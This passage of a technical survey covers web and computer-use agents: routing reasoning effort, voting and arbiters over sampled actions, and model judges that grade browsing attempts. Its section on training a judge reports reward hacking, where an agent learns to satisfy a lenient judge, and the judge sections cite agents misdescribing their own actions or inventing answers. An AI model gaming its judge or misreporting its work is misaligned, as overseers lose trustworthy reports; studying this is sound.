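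Comparing fixed settings may be the wrong approach, since steps differ so much in difficulty. *Ares* (2026) uses a router to choose the level of reasoning effort for each step. On WebArena, the router mostly chose low effort for the first few steps and high effort more often later, when the pages were more complex and the history longer. It chose high effort most often for decisions to go back or branch off in a new direction. OpenWebRL's agent learned a similar pattern without a router, using its extra reasoning on obstacles and failed attempts.

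More effort can also change what the model reasons about. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning into categories and found that, at higher effort, agents sometimes spent a smaller share of it drawing conclusions from information they already had and a larger share retrieving and interpreting information, verifying results and recovering from errors. The pattern varied a lot between tasks. Where it holds, asking a model to think harder partly means asking it to gather and check more information, much as the thinking prompt doubled o4-mini's number of interactions.

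For this reason, tokens per step are a misleading measure of how much reasoning an agent uses. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) instead reports success alongside the total number of reasoning tokens in an attempt, on tasks that include 500 simulated shopping instructions. An agent can use fewer tokens in total by thinking at length once and avoiding five wrong clicks than by thinking briefly at every step of a loop.

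## Sampling several candidate actions at each step

The model can propose several candidate actions by answering the same prompt several times, rather than reasoning longer about one action. The system then executes one of the candidates. The browser changes only after that choice, so rejected candidates use tokens but can't have effects such as placing an order.

### Counting votes

The simplest way to choose is majority voting. The model samples N actions, the system groups the ones that mean the same thing, and the agent executes the action with the largest group, even if that group holds less than half the votes. If n(a) samples propose action a, its share of the vote is p(a) = n(a)/N. Two numbers describe how well the samples agree:

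- **Entropy**, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), is 0 when every sample agrees and grows as the votes spread out.
- **Margin**, Δ = p(first) − p(second), is the lead of the most popular action over the runner-up.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* describes an agent looking for meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. The right category was further down the page, and nine of ten sampled actions were to scroll down. If the tenth was a different action, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 and the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

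Now suppose that in the blanket task four samples open the "sort by price" menu, three go to the second page of results, and three open the first red blanket. The entropy is about 1.09, almost the maximum for three options (ln 3 ≈ 1.10), and the margin is only 0.1. If one of the four had gone to the second page instead, that action would have had the most votes.

Merging equivalent actions is easy when the page's elements are numbered, because two clicks on element 15 are the same action. Text is harder to merge, because one sample may finish with the answer "N/A" and another with "Not found", and a plain count treats these as different answers. The study therefore uses another language model to group typed text, search queries and final answers, with instructions to keep them separate if in doubt.

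### When more votes make the agent worse

The agent in the study ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and read the page's HTML without screenshots.

| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
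| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, five samples per step gave most of the gain, and going from 10 to 20 doubled token use without improving results. On Online-Mind2Web, each increase in the number of samples lowered the agent's score. The total drop of 7.5 points comes from single runs, but it is more than two standard errors, so it is probably real.

The researchers think this probably happens because votes split between different versions of the same action. Suppose 60% of samples search for a red blanket, divided equally among three wordings, and 40% click a wrong link. A single sample is right 60% of the time. With many samples, each wording gets about 20% of the votes, so the wrong link nearly always wins with about 40%.

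On GoBrowse, a set of 341 shorter web tasks, success without merging fell from 83.3% with one sample to 80.1% with 32. With merging, success was 84.5% with eight samples and 82.1% with 16. The standard error is about 2 points, so these results fit the explanation but are only weak evidence for it.

The Online-Mind2Web runs already included merging, so any vote splitting there must come from duplicates that the merging missed. There could be many of these, because merging only compares actions on the same element, and a product's picture and title are separate elements that often link to the same page.

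Voting can also do harm without any duplicates, because it makes the action the model is most likely to sample even more likely to be chosen. On a step with two options, if each sample is right with probability 0.6, a vote of five is right about 68% of the time and a vote of 20 about 81%, with ties split evenly. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, those figures fall to about 32% and 19%. Adding votes therefore makes the agent less likely to complete a task that depends on a step where most samples are wrong. Online-Mind2Web, where the agent failed more than three quarters of the tasks to begin with, probably has more of these steps. The study doesn't separate this effect from vote splitting.

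### Letting a model choose

Voting doesn't use the page after the candidates are sampled. An arbiter is another model call that takes in the task, the earlier actions, the current page and the distinct candidates, then chooses one of the candidates. It is prompted to choose an action that advances the task, is possible on the page and doesn't repeat a failed attempt. In the study, the arbiter was also gpt-oss-120b.

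With five candidate actions sampled per step, using an arbiter to choose among them raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, a gain of about two standard errors. On WebArena-Lite it made almost no difference (42.4% against 42.8%). Ten arbiters voting on the choice reached 44.6% on WebArena-Lite and 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web, while 20 arbiters scored lower on both and used up to 2.8 million tokens per task. A more elaborate method that repeatedly combined and rewrote the candidates needed up to 80 model calls per step and reached 43.6% on WebArena-Lite.

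The average gain is small partly because an arbiter can overrule a correct consensus. In the meat-substitute task, nine samples proposed scrolling, but the arbiter clicked "Pantry Staples" instead. This led to the wrong category, and the attempt failed.

To see whether such overrides are associated with failure more generally, the researchers checked 495 attempts that used an arbiter for steps where it had overruled a strong consensus, meaning that the most popular action had a margin above 0.7. The success rate was 46.9% for attempts with no such override, 35.0% for those with at least one (p = 0.026), and 29.6% for those with two or more.

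The overrides may not have caused the whole difference, because long attempts give the arbiter more chances to overrule a consensus and often fail for other reasons. A direct comparison with voting is more convincing. The arbiter did 4.4 points worse than voting on tasks with low average entropy and 4 to 6 points better on tasks with higher entropy.

### Calling the arbiter only on contested steps

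Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling (CATTS), the method that the study proposes, uses the votes to decide when to call the arbiter. It computes an uncertainty score U, which is either the entropy H or 1 − Δ, and compares it with a threshold τ:

- If U ≤ τ, the agent executes the most popular action.
- If U > τ, the arbiter chooses.

In the margin version with τ = 0.5, the 9–1 split has U = 0.2, so the agent scrolls down. The 4–3–3 split has U = 0.9 and goes to the arbiter. The table shows the results with five samples per step and the best threshold for each version.

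| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS, entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS, margin | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

On WebArena-Lite, CATTS scored 5.5 points higher than voting and used 12% fewer tokens, even though it makes additional model calls. Better choices may have led to shorter attempts. Compared with the plain agent, which samples one action at each step, CATTS scored 9.1 points higher and used about four times as many tokens.

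On Online-Mind2Web, CATTS beat voting by 11.8 points, more than three standard errors. Adding an arbiter accounted for 7.2 of those points, and the gate added the other 4.6, which is little more than one standard error.

The gate also has very little effect with five votes. At τ = 0.5, the margin version differs from calling the arbiter at every step only when the votes split 4–1. If all five agree, the arbiter has nothing to choose between. A 4–1 split has U = 0.4, which is below the threshold, and every other split has U of at least 0.6. The evidence about harmful overrides doesn't cover 4–1 splits, because their margin is 0.6 and the analysis counted only margins above 0.7.

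### Does the gain depend on the threshold?

The researchers tried seven thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, and the table shows the scores for the best ones. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so 47.9% probably overstates what a user would get.

The full results show how noisy the scores are. With five votes, U in the margin version can only be 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 define the same rule, provided that all five samples give a valid action. Yet the agent scored 45.5% with one and 47.9% with the other, a difference of four tasks out of 165 that can only be chance. Every score in the threshold comparison corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, which suggests one run per threshold, whereas the voting scores are averages over three runs.

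The study partly addresses the objection by averaging over all seven thresholds, which gives 45.6% on WebArena-Lite, 2.4 points above the best voting score and 3.2 above voting with the same number of samples. This is a fairer estimate of the gain, but the gain is still small for 165 tasks.

The paper also simulates a user who has only a few tasks with which to choose a threshold. The researchers drew 10% of the tasks at random, picked the threshold that did best on them, and looked up its score on the whole benchmark. Over 200 repetitions with ten samples per step, the chosen threshold scored about 1 point lower than the best threshold on WebArena-Lite. On Online-Mind2Web, the gap was 1.1 points with entropy and 1.8 with the margin.

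These losses are small mainly because the thresholds all score about the same. With the entropy version on WebArena-Lite, choosing a threshold without tuning would lower the score by only about 1.7 points, so users don't need to tune it carefully. However, the simulation reuses the same recorded runs, so it doesn't show whether the gate would still beat voting in new ones. The best entropy threshold with ten samples was 0.2, which would send even a 9–1 split to the arbiter. This threshold should have done poorly if the gain came mainly from protecting a strong consensus.

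Tests with a threshold of 0.5 on other models and tasks are better evidence, because 0.5 is the default that the study recommends:

| Setting | Samples | Majority vote | Arbiter at every step | CATTS, margin, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, WebArena-Lite | 5 | 42.2% | 43.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, WebArena-Lite | 5 | 34.5% | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GoBrowse | 10 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 90.4% |

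CATTS came first in all three, beating the arbiter by under 1 point to nearly 5 points. With Qwen3.5, voting among five samples did no better than taking a single sample. CATTS didn't always save tokens. With Qwen3.5, it used 544,000 per task, compared with 525,000 for voting.

### Agents that work from screenshots

Voting is harder for an agent that clicks on coordinates, because two sampled clicks may target the same button but land a few pixels apart. Counting only exact matches would treat them as different actions.

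*Bel* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) tests two ways to keep nearby clicks from splitting the vote. The first divides the screen into a 100 × 100 grid and merges clicks in the same cell. On a 1280 × 960 pixel page, each cell measures about 13 × 10 pixels, so clicks on one wide button can fall in different cells and still split the vote. The second draws a 50-pixel square around each click, finds the area where the most squares overlap, and executes the click nearest the centre of that area.

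They compared these rules with CATTS and their own method, Bel, on Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded steps from real websites. The agent sees a screenshot and predicts one action, which is right if it has the correct element, operation and text. Each method chose from the same nine candidates: the model's default action and eight random samples.

| Method | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
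|---|---|---|---|
| Default action | 38.0% | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote, grid | 42.5% | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| Majority vote, overlapping squares | 42.5% | 50.3% | 23.1% |
| CATTS | 42.3% | 48.4% | 21.1% |
| Bel | 50.8% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| At least one candidate right | 63.2% | 68.1% | 38.2% |

CATTS did not reliably improve on voting here. The models were small and each acted as its own arbiter, so a model that couldn't identify the right button when proposing a click may have been no better at judging the proposals. The arbiter also received the clicks as text coordinates, which give little indication of what is being clicked, even alongside the screenshot.

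Bel draws each candidate click as a red circle on its own copy of the screenshot. Jev, a separate commercial model, then estimates the probability that each click is correct. Bel replaces the default action only if that action's estimated probability falls below a threshold and another candidate leads it by a set margin. Fan and colleagues found that Jev chose significantly worse when it received the screenshot and the coordinates without the circle.

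The bottom row of the table shows how much the agent could still gain by choosing better among the candidates. For GUI-R1-3B, the nine candidates included a correct action on 63.2% of steps, but voting selected one on only 42.5%. *ScaleDiag* (2026) similarly concludes that, when locating click targets, repeated sampling makes a correct candidate more likely, but the agent still needs a reliable way to select it.

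Some researchers train a model specifically to choose among the sampled actions. *GAIA* (2026) trains a critic to estimate how likely each action is to be correct and executes the highest-rated one. The critic in *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives continuous scores for how well an action fits the instruction. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the GAIA critic scored 45.3% with GUI-R1-3B, higher than voting but lower than Bel.

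Choosing better actions on recorded steps doesn't guarantee more finished tasks, because the agent's mistakes don't affect the steps that follow. Fan and colleagues therefore also ran Bel live on Android phone tasks and on MiniWoB++, a set of short exercises on simple web pages. It beat voting with both models they tried, and all four 95% confidence intervals for its lead excluded zero, with the widest running from 5.4 to 15.6 points. They didn't test CATTS live.

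Part of the difference came from premature stops. When the default action was to end the task and another candidate existed, Bel chose to continue in 76% to 92% of cases, while voting did so in at most 25%. If an agent tends to stop early, stopping will usually be the most common action among its samples, so voting will select it.

For stronger models, the gains look smaller. In *GTA1*, Yan Yang, Dongxu Li and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 propose eight actions at each step and then judge them from the screenshot. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, this raised the success rate from 41.3% to 43.4% with a 50-step limit and from 43.4% to 45.2% with a 100-step limit. Each gain is less than one standard error. Eight candidates with a 50-step limit had the same success rate as one candidate with a 100-step limit. Since candidates can run in parallel but steps can't, sampling may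 at least save time.

### When disagreement is the wrong signal

CATTS assumes that extra computation is most useful where the model is least certain. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, tested this assumption directly. They define the value of extra computation at a state s as

U(s) = E[reward | extra computation] − E[reward | default action],

and measured how it correlates with the entropy of the model's output in six text environments. (This U is a benefit, unlike the uncertainty score in CATTS.)

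The correlation changed sign between settings. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, it was −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues explain this with two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be uncertain which of several good options to choose, in which case comparing them helps, or it may lack the information it needs, in which case comparing guesses can make a bad one look convincing. An agent on the wrong page of a shop lacks information, so it would do better to look elsewhere than to debate longer about which blanket to open.

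On WebShop, a simulated shop and the closest of the six to a browsing task, the correlation was positive for all three models, between 0.13 and 0.34, which supports the assumption behind CATTS. But with Qwen3-4B the correlation appeared only in the earlier steps of an attempt, and the number of actions available on the page was a better predictor than entropy.

Li and colleagues also used disagreement among five votes, as in CATTS, to decide when to run their own form of extra computation. With Qwen3-4B on WebShop, this vote-based gate reached only 16.0%. Their method, DIAL, reached 43.8% with less than half the compute. Running the extra computation at every step also reached 43.8%, but used more compute than DIAL. The vote-based gate must therefore have skipped many steps where the extra computation would have helped. Agreement among a small model's samples is apparently weak evidence that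 they are right.

DIAL learns from trial runs when to use extra computation. At randomly chosen steps, it copies the environment, tries both the default action and the one that extra computation suggests, and records which does better. It then fits a logistic regression on features such as the step number and the number of available actions. The trial runs require an environment that software can copy, so they can't be done on a live shop.

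Voting can also miss loops. If an agent keeps scrolling up and down the same page, all ten samples may propose the next scroll, giving an entropy of zero. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's recent history instead. A small model acts by default, and a lightweight classifier reads its last few reasoning texts and actions. If the classifier predicts that the agent is stuck, a larger model takes over.

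A second classifier detects milestones, such as a finished search. At each milestone, the larger model compares the current screenshot with the one from the previous milestone and checks whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. This is meant to catch an agent that is steadily working towards the wrong goal while its votes and actions look normal.

On OSWorld and WebArena, this arrangement came close to the success rates of the larger models running alone, and it cut costs by up to 74.6% and waiting time by up to 45.8%. These savings are possible because most steps are routine and a cheap model can handle them. The routing of reasoning effort in *Ares* is based on the same observation.

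## How a multimodal model judges a browsing attempt

An agent that orders a blanket can't always tell whether it ordered the right one. On a benchmark, the oracle checks the shop's database. In real use, a verifier, which many papers call a judge, makes this judgment instead.

### What a verifier receives and returns

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, built early verifiers intended to work on any website. Each verifier received the instruction, the agent's actions and the final screenshot, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. In one version, GPT-4V viewed the screenshot directly and reasoned before giving a verdict. In another, an open vision model described the screenshot, and a text-only model used the description to judge the attempt. Pan and colleagues withheld the instruction from the vision model because seeing it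 made the model more likely to invent details that suited the task but weren't on the page.

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, define a verifier as a function r(q, τ) that takes a task q and an attempt τ and returns a number, sometimes with text. Verifiers do three different jobs:

- **Judging a finished attempt.** The verifier reviews the attempt after the agent stops and returns success or failure, or a score.
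- **Scoring an unfinished attempt.** The verifier sees the pages so far, or a proposed next action, and estimates how promising it is. Tree search uses such a verifier as its value function.
- **Giving written feedback.** The verifier explains what is wrong or missing, and the agent reads the explanation before it continues or tries again.

A single call can both judge an attempt and give feedback on it. The prompt that Andrade and colleagues use, for example, asks for reasoning, a verdict and then feedback. But the feedback depends on the verdict, so a verifier that wrongly judges an order to be complete won't send the agent back to the checkout.

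Verifiers also differ in the inputs they receive. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare several in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. The WebVoyager judge gets the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its actions. WebJudge gets the actions and a few relevant screenshots, but it doesn't get the final answer, which the agent may have made up.

Showing a judge more doesn't always help. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges against expert labels of 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks. When GPT-4o mini judged from the final screenshot, 64.5% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. The figure was 61.5% with the final accessibility tree instead, and 62.1% with both. With neither, it was still 60.7%, so the judge seems to have relied mostly on the agent's own record of its actions.

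### Two kinds of mistake

Pan and colleagues' main verifiers agreed with WebArena's oracle on 74% to 82% of attempts. A program that rejected every attempt would have agreed about 85% of the time, because the agent being judged succeeded on only about 15% of tasks.

Three other measures are more informative:

- The **true positive rate** (TPR), also called recall, is the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepts.
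- The **true negative rate** (TNR) is the share of failed attempts that it rejects.
- **Precision** is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded.

Precision and accuracy both depend on the agent's success rate s:

precision = TPR·s / (TPR·s + (1 − TNR)(1 − s))

accuracy = TPR·s + TNR·(1 − s)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of successes but rejects only 50% of failures. Its other scores then depend on which agent it judges:

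| Agent's success rate | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 59% | 34% |
| 47% | 69% | 61% |
| 80% | 82% | 88% |

The verifier misses half of all failures in every row, but it would look good if judged only by its 90% recall or only by its accuracy in the last row.

### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues tested models from more than 13 families, by their count, as verifiers on about 1,300 attempts. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash made 910 of the attempts on VisualWebArena and succeeded in 47% of them. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent trained to operate computers, made the rest on OSWorld's desktop tasks and succeeded in 22%. Each verifier saw the screenshots and actions and labeled the attempt a success, partial success or failure, and partial success counted as failure.

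All the models accepted too many failed attempts, a tendency that Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. The last two columns below give the results with their remedy, self-grounded verification (SGV).

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | TPR with SGV | TNR with SGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 89% | 54% |
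| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 92% | 53% | 91% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

There were roughly 770 failed attempts, so the standard error of each true negative rate is under 2 points. GPT-5 with thinking was the best of the models. It rejected 78% of the failures overall, with 86% on the desktop tasks but only 71% on VisualWebArena.

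A model's preference for its own writing can't explain the bias, because the verifiers didn't see the agent's reasoning, and verifiers from different model families than the agent made the same mistake. The bias was worse when the agent was stronger than the verifier. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 42% of a GPT-4o agent's failed attempts, but only 28% of the stronger Gemini 2.5 agent's.

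A good agent's failures are probably harder to spot because they look more like successes. The results by attempt length are consistent with this. Averaged over three verifiers, the true negative rate on VisualWebArena (the share of failed attempts correctly judged as failures) was 40% for attempts of up to five steps and 65% for those of twenty or more. A failed attempt that runs to twenty steps usually contains plenty of evidence that something went wrong.

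Lù and colleagues give examples of errors that judges miss. An agent told to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box put the right one in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had purchased the cereal. Another agent, told to open the product in the second row and second column, opened one in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted this description. A third found the travel time the user wanted but reported that the task was impossible, and the judge accepted this too.

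Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge might eliminate the second of these errors, but it wouldn't eliminate the other two. Andrade and colleagues found a stranger case, in which a verifier accepted an answer that no page in the attempt supported.

### Why reasoning, voting and rewording don't remove the bias

An obvious response is to give the verifier more computation. Andrade and colleagues tried several ways of doing so with Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena:

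| Method | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91% | 44% |
| Chain-of-thought | 90% | 47% |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 8 | 92% | 48% |
| Chain-of-thought, no "partial success" option | 90% | 36% |
| Prompt and criteria from Pan and colleagues | 83% | 53% |
| Thinking mode | 90% | 55% |
| Thinking mode, majority of 8 | 91% | 55% |
| SGV | 84% | 71% |

Chain-of-thought helped very little. The verifier has the attempt in its context when it writes its reasoning, and Andrade and colleagues found that it often made up a justification for what the agent had done. The thinking mode helped more, but the verifier still accepted 45% of the failed attempts.

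Voting fails here for the same reason it failed on difficult steps, where more samples only made the model's usual choice more certain. Without thinking, a single sampled verdict on a failed attempt was right 48% of the time, so correct verdicts were not the majority. With thinking, it was right 55% of the time. If every failed attempt had a 55% chance of being judged correctly, a vote of eight would catch about 61% of them. Voting actually caught 55%, which suggests that the model misjudges the same attempts every time.

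The vote counts do contain some information. Andrade and colleagues used 605 attempts with known outcomes to learn what share of the eight votes should be required to accept an attempt. This raised the true negative rate from 41% to 68% but lowered the true positive rate from 92% to 77%. SGV did better on both measures without needing eight samples per attempt or labelled attempts, which a user on a new website is unlikely to have.

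Changing the question didn't help much either. Andrade and colleagues wrote 28 scoring templates that reworded the labels, shuffled their order, replaced them with numbers or added an "uncertain" option. On average, the verifier called 70% of attempts successful, when 57% were, and it chose "uncertain" about 1% of the time. With one of the numerical scales, it gave 74% of attempts a confidence of at least 0.9. Rescaling such scores barely helps, because it can't separate attempts with the same score.

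Removing the "partial success" option lowered the true negative rate from 47% to 36%, perhaps because the verifier had been using it for doubtful attempts that it would not mark as failures. A web search tool made little difference to the rate (44% with it and 47% without).

Andrade and colleagues suspect that training causes this. Models are trained on human ratings, which can reward an agreeable answer over a true one, and they may not use relevant information from training unless the prompt elicits it. The researchers didn't directly test whether ratings were a cause, but the success of their remedy supports the explanation about prompting.

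### Self-grounded verification

SGV splits the judgment into two calls to the same model:

1. The model receives the task q and the first screenshot s₀, but nothing the agent did. It describes how people usually complete such a task. In symbols, it samples a description k from P(k | q, s₀).
2. The model receives the task, the whole attempt τ, the scoring criteria C and its own description k. It then reasons and gives a verdict r, sampled from P(r | q, τ, C, k).

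For the blanket task, the first call might produce a description that includes sorting the category by price, checking the colour and completing the checkout. Suppose the agent searched for "red blanket", put the first result in the basket and stopped. Nothing on its last page looks wrong, but the second call has the description, and the attempt lacks the sorting and checkout steps. Andrade and colleagues show a similar attempt, for which the ordinary verifiers produced arguments for success, while the SGV verifier detected that the agent had never compared prices.

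The verifier rejects more failures when the first call leaves out the attempt. When one prompt asked for both the description and the verdict, the true negative rate was 49%, against 47% for the ordinary verifier. Splitting the same prompts into two calls raised it to 67%, and a prompt written for the first call raised it to 71%. When the attempt is included, the model tends to describe whatever the agent did as the normal way to do the task.

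The description doesn't have to be very good. When a weaker model wrote it, the true negative rate was 69%, and when random noise was added to the description, the rate was 68%. Using three descriptions from three different model families gave the best rate, 76%, but lowered the true positive rate from 84% to 82%.

Across all the models, SGV raised the true negative rate by up to 25 points and accuracy by up to 14 points. It also made the verifiers stricter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena, the true negative rate rose from 47% to 71%, while the true positive rate fell from 90% to 84%. Over 910 attempts, the verifier would catch about 116 more failures and wrongly reject about 26 more successes.

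This trade-off is good for an agent that succeeds half the time, but it gets worse as the agent improves. At these rates, SGV raises accuracy only if 24(1 − s) is greater than 6s, where s is the agent's success rate, which means s must be below 80%. Above 80%, SGV could still be worth using if accepting a failure is worse than rejecting a success, as it may be when the user will act on the result.

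Some of the rejected successes are also debatable. When an agent asked to buy the cheapest product buys the first search result, the oracle accepts the attempt if that product happens to be the cheapest. The SGV verifier may reject it because the agent never checked other prices. A verifier meant to predict benchmark scores should accept the attempt, but a user might prefer one that rejects it.

SGV can't correct perception errors. In one attempt, the agent and the verifier both miscounted the objects in an image, and a description of how to do the task didn't help them count correctly.

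### Newer judges tested against people

The most precise judge that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025, GPT-4o given the final accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The rule-based graders built into WebArena and the other benchmarks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%. The judges were very unreliable at detecting unwanted side effects, such as buying extra products. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right about 7% of the time.

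Later judges passed 70% precision fairly quickly. On the VisualWebArena attempts from AgentRewardBench, Andrade and colleagues measured 80% precision for OpenAI's o4-mini alone and 86% with SGV. They warn that this test is easier than their own, because weaker agents produced the attempts and many of the failures were endless loops or broken pages.

Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier first writes a scoring rubric from the task alone. It then rates every screenshot's relevance to each rubric item and examines the most relevant ones for that item. It scores the attempt from the action history and then again with the screenshots, which can expose claims the agent made up. A separate pass looks for side effects.

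Rosset and colleagues have the rubric written before the verifier sees the attempt, for much the same reason that SGV uses two calls. When one call both wrote and applied the rubric, the model invented criteria that suited what the agent had done. They estimate that good rubric design alone accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

The verifier returns two results. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the number of rubric points earned divided by the number available, leaving out items that turned out not to apply. An agent that finds the right blanket but reaches a login page it has no password for gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. This difference could help in deciding what to do next, since another attempt would probably reach the same login page.

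Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled another 106 from Online-Mind2Web. The table covers only outcome.

| Verifier | Model | TPR, in-house | TNR, in-house | TPR, outside | TNR, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 76% | 55% | 88% | 40% |
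| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 56% | 90% | 82% | 72% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 67% | 78% | 88% | 60% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 93% | 71% | 74% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 99% | 69% | 92% |

With GPT-5.2, the two older judges caught many more failures but also rejected many more successes. On the in-house attempts, WebJudge with GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of the successes, which is the reverse of agreement bias. The bias may therefore not appear in every new model, and anyone who upgrades a judge's model should measure both error rates again.

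The in-house result probably overstates the Universal Verifier's performance, because Rosset and colleagues used those 140 attempts to develop it. The outside set is a fairer test, but it contains only about 17 successes, judging from the accuracy figures, so the 69% true positive rate has a standard error of about 11 points. Because successes were so rare, precision was only a little above 60%, even with a true negative rate of 92%.

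Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. On the outside set, the Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. After reading its reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Persuasion could explain some of these changes, but Rosset and colleagues report that the verifier had found failures the annotators missed.

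*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends these tests to phone tasks, comparing judges with human labels. *AJ-Bench* (2026) extends them to judges that can use tools and interact with the environment, instead of only reading a record of the attempt. For the blanket task, such a judge could look for the order in the order history, which is close to what the oracle does.

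### Training a judge

Calling a large model for every verdict is expensive, particularly during training. A typical OpenWebRL training run needed 43,200 verdicts, and getting them from GPT-4.1 cost about $545. To avoid this expense, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 attempts to train an 8-billion-parameter judge to produce both the explanation and the verdict.

On 500 new attempts, the small trained judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. Agents trained with the small judge averaged a 68.3% success rate on the three live benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for agents trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

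When an untrained model of the same size, Qwen3-VL-8B, served as the judge, the agent's rewards rose above those in the other runs, but its real success rate ended up much lower. This is reward hacking, where the agent learns to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task. An agent in training makes thousands of attempts, and the training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Picking the best of a few attempts exploits the judge's errors less, but it still favours attempts that the judge overrates.

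The 89.8% figure measures the trained judge's agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. Andrade and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 rejected only 52% of failures on VisualWebArena, with a different prompt and different attempts, and a judge trained to copy it may be lenient too. The trained judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.1%. Given that score and the 89.8% agreement, the judge could have accepted up to a quarter of the attempts GPT-4.1 rejected. Even so, the training worked, so a judge can apparently make a fair number of mistakes and still be useful, as long as the agent doesn't learn to exploit them.

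### Scoring single steps

Judging an attempt after it ends is too late to prevent a purchase. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a process reward model, a verifier that scores each proposed action before the browser carries it out.

The model first turns the instruction into a checklist of a few subgoals. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and then labels every item "Yes", "In progress" or "No". The score uses the probabilities of those labels. For a checklist of L items, page o and action a,

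r(o, a) = (1/L) Σₗ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In progress)],

where the sum runs over the items. Kim and colleagues average this over several samples of the feedback.

Suppose the checklist for the blanket task is to reach the category, find the cheapest red blanket and place the order. The agent is already in the category, so the first item scores 1. "In progress" counts as half. If the model assigns the second item a probability of 0.8 for "In progress" and 0 for "Yes" when the agent sorts by price, that action scores (1 + 0.4 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.47. If the probability of "In progress" is only 0.3 for opening the first red blanket, that action scores about 0.38, so the agent sorts by price.

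To build training data, Kim and colleagues had people demonstrate tasks, then sampled other actions from several models and treated them as wrong. This gave about 40,000 preference pairs. Some of these actions would have worked just as well, such as clicking on a search box before typing instead of typing into it directly. Simple rules filtered out some of them, but probably not all.

In the test, the model had to pick the demonstrated action from five candidates at each step. On WebArena tasks, the version with 8 billion parameters chose correctly at every step in 85% of attempts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each did so in 15% of attempts with a checklist, and GPT-4o mini did so in 5% without one. All the WebArena percentages are multiples of five, which suggests the test had only 20 attempts, but a 70-point gap is too large to be chance.

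The test is also harsh, since a model that is right on 80% of steps would get every step right in only 17% of eight-step attempts. GPT-4o may therefore pick the right action on most steps despite its low scores, but the scores suggest that an agent relying on it for every step of a long task would make at least one mistake.

Adding screenshots to the text gave mixed results here too. The 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd improved from 60% to 65% on WebArena, a difference that would be one attempt, but got worse on all three sets of Mind2Web tasks. Both GPT-4o models did worse with screenshots on WebArena when they had a checklist.

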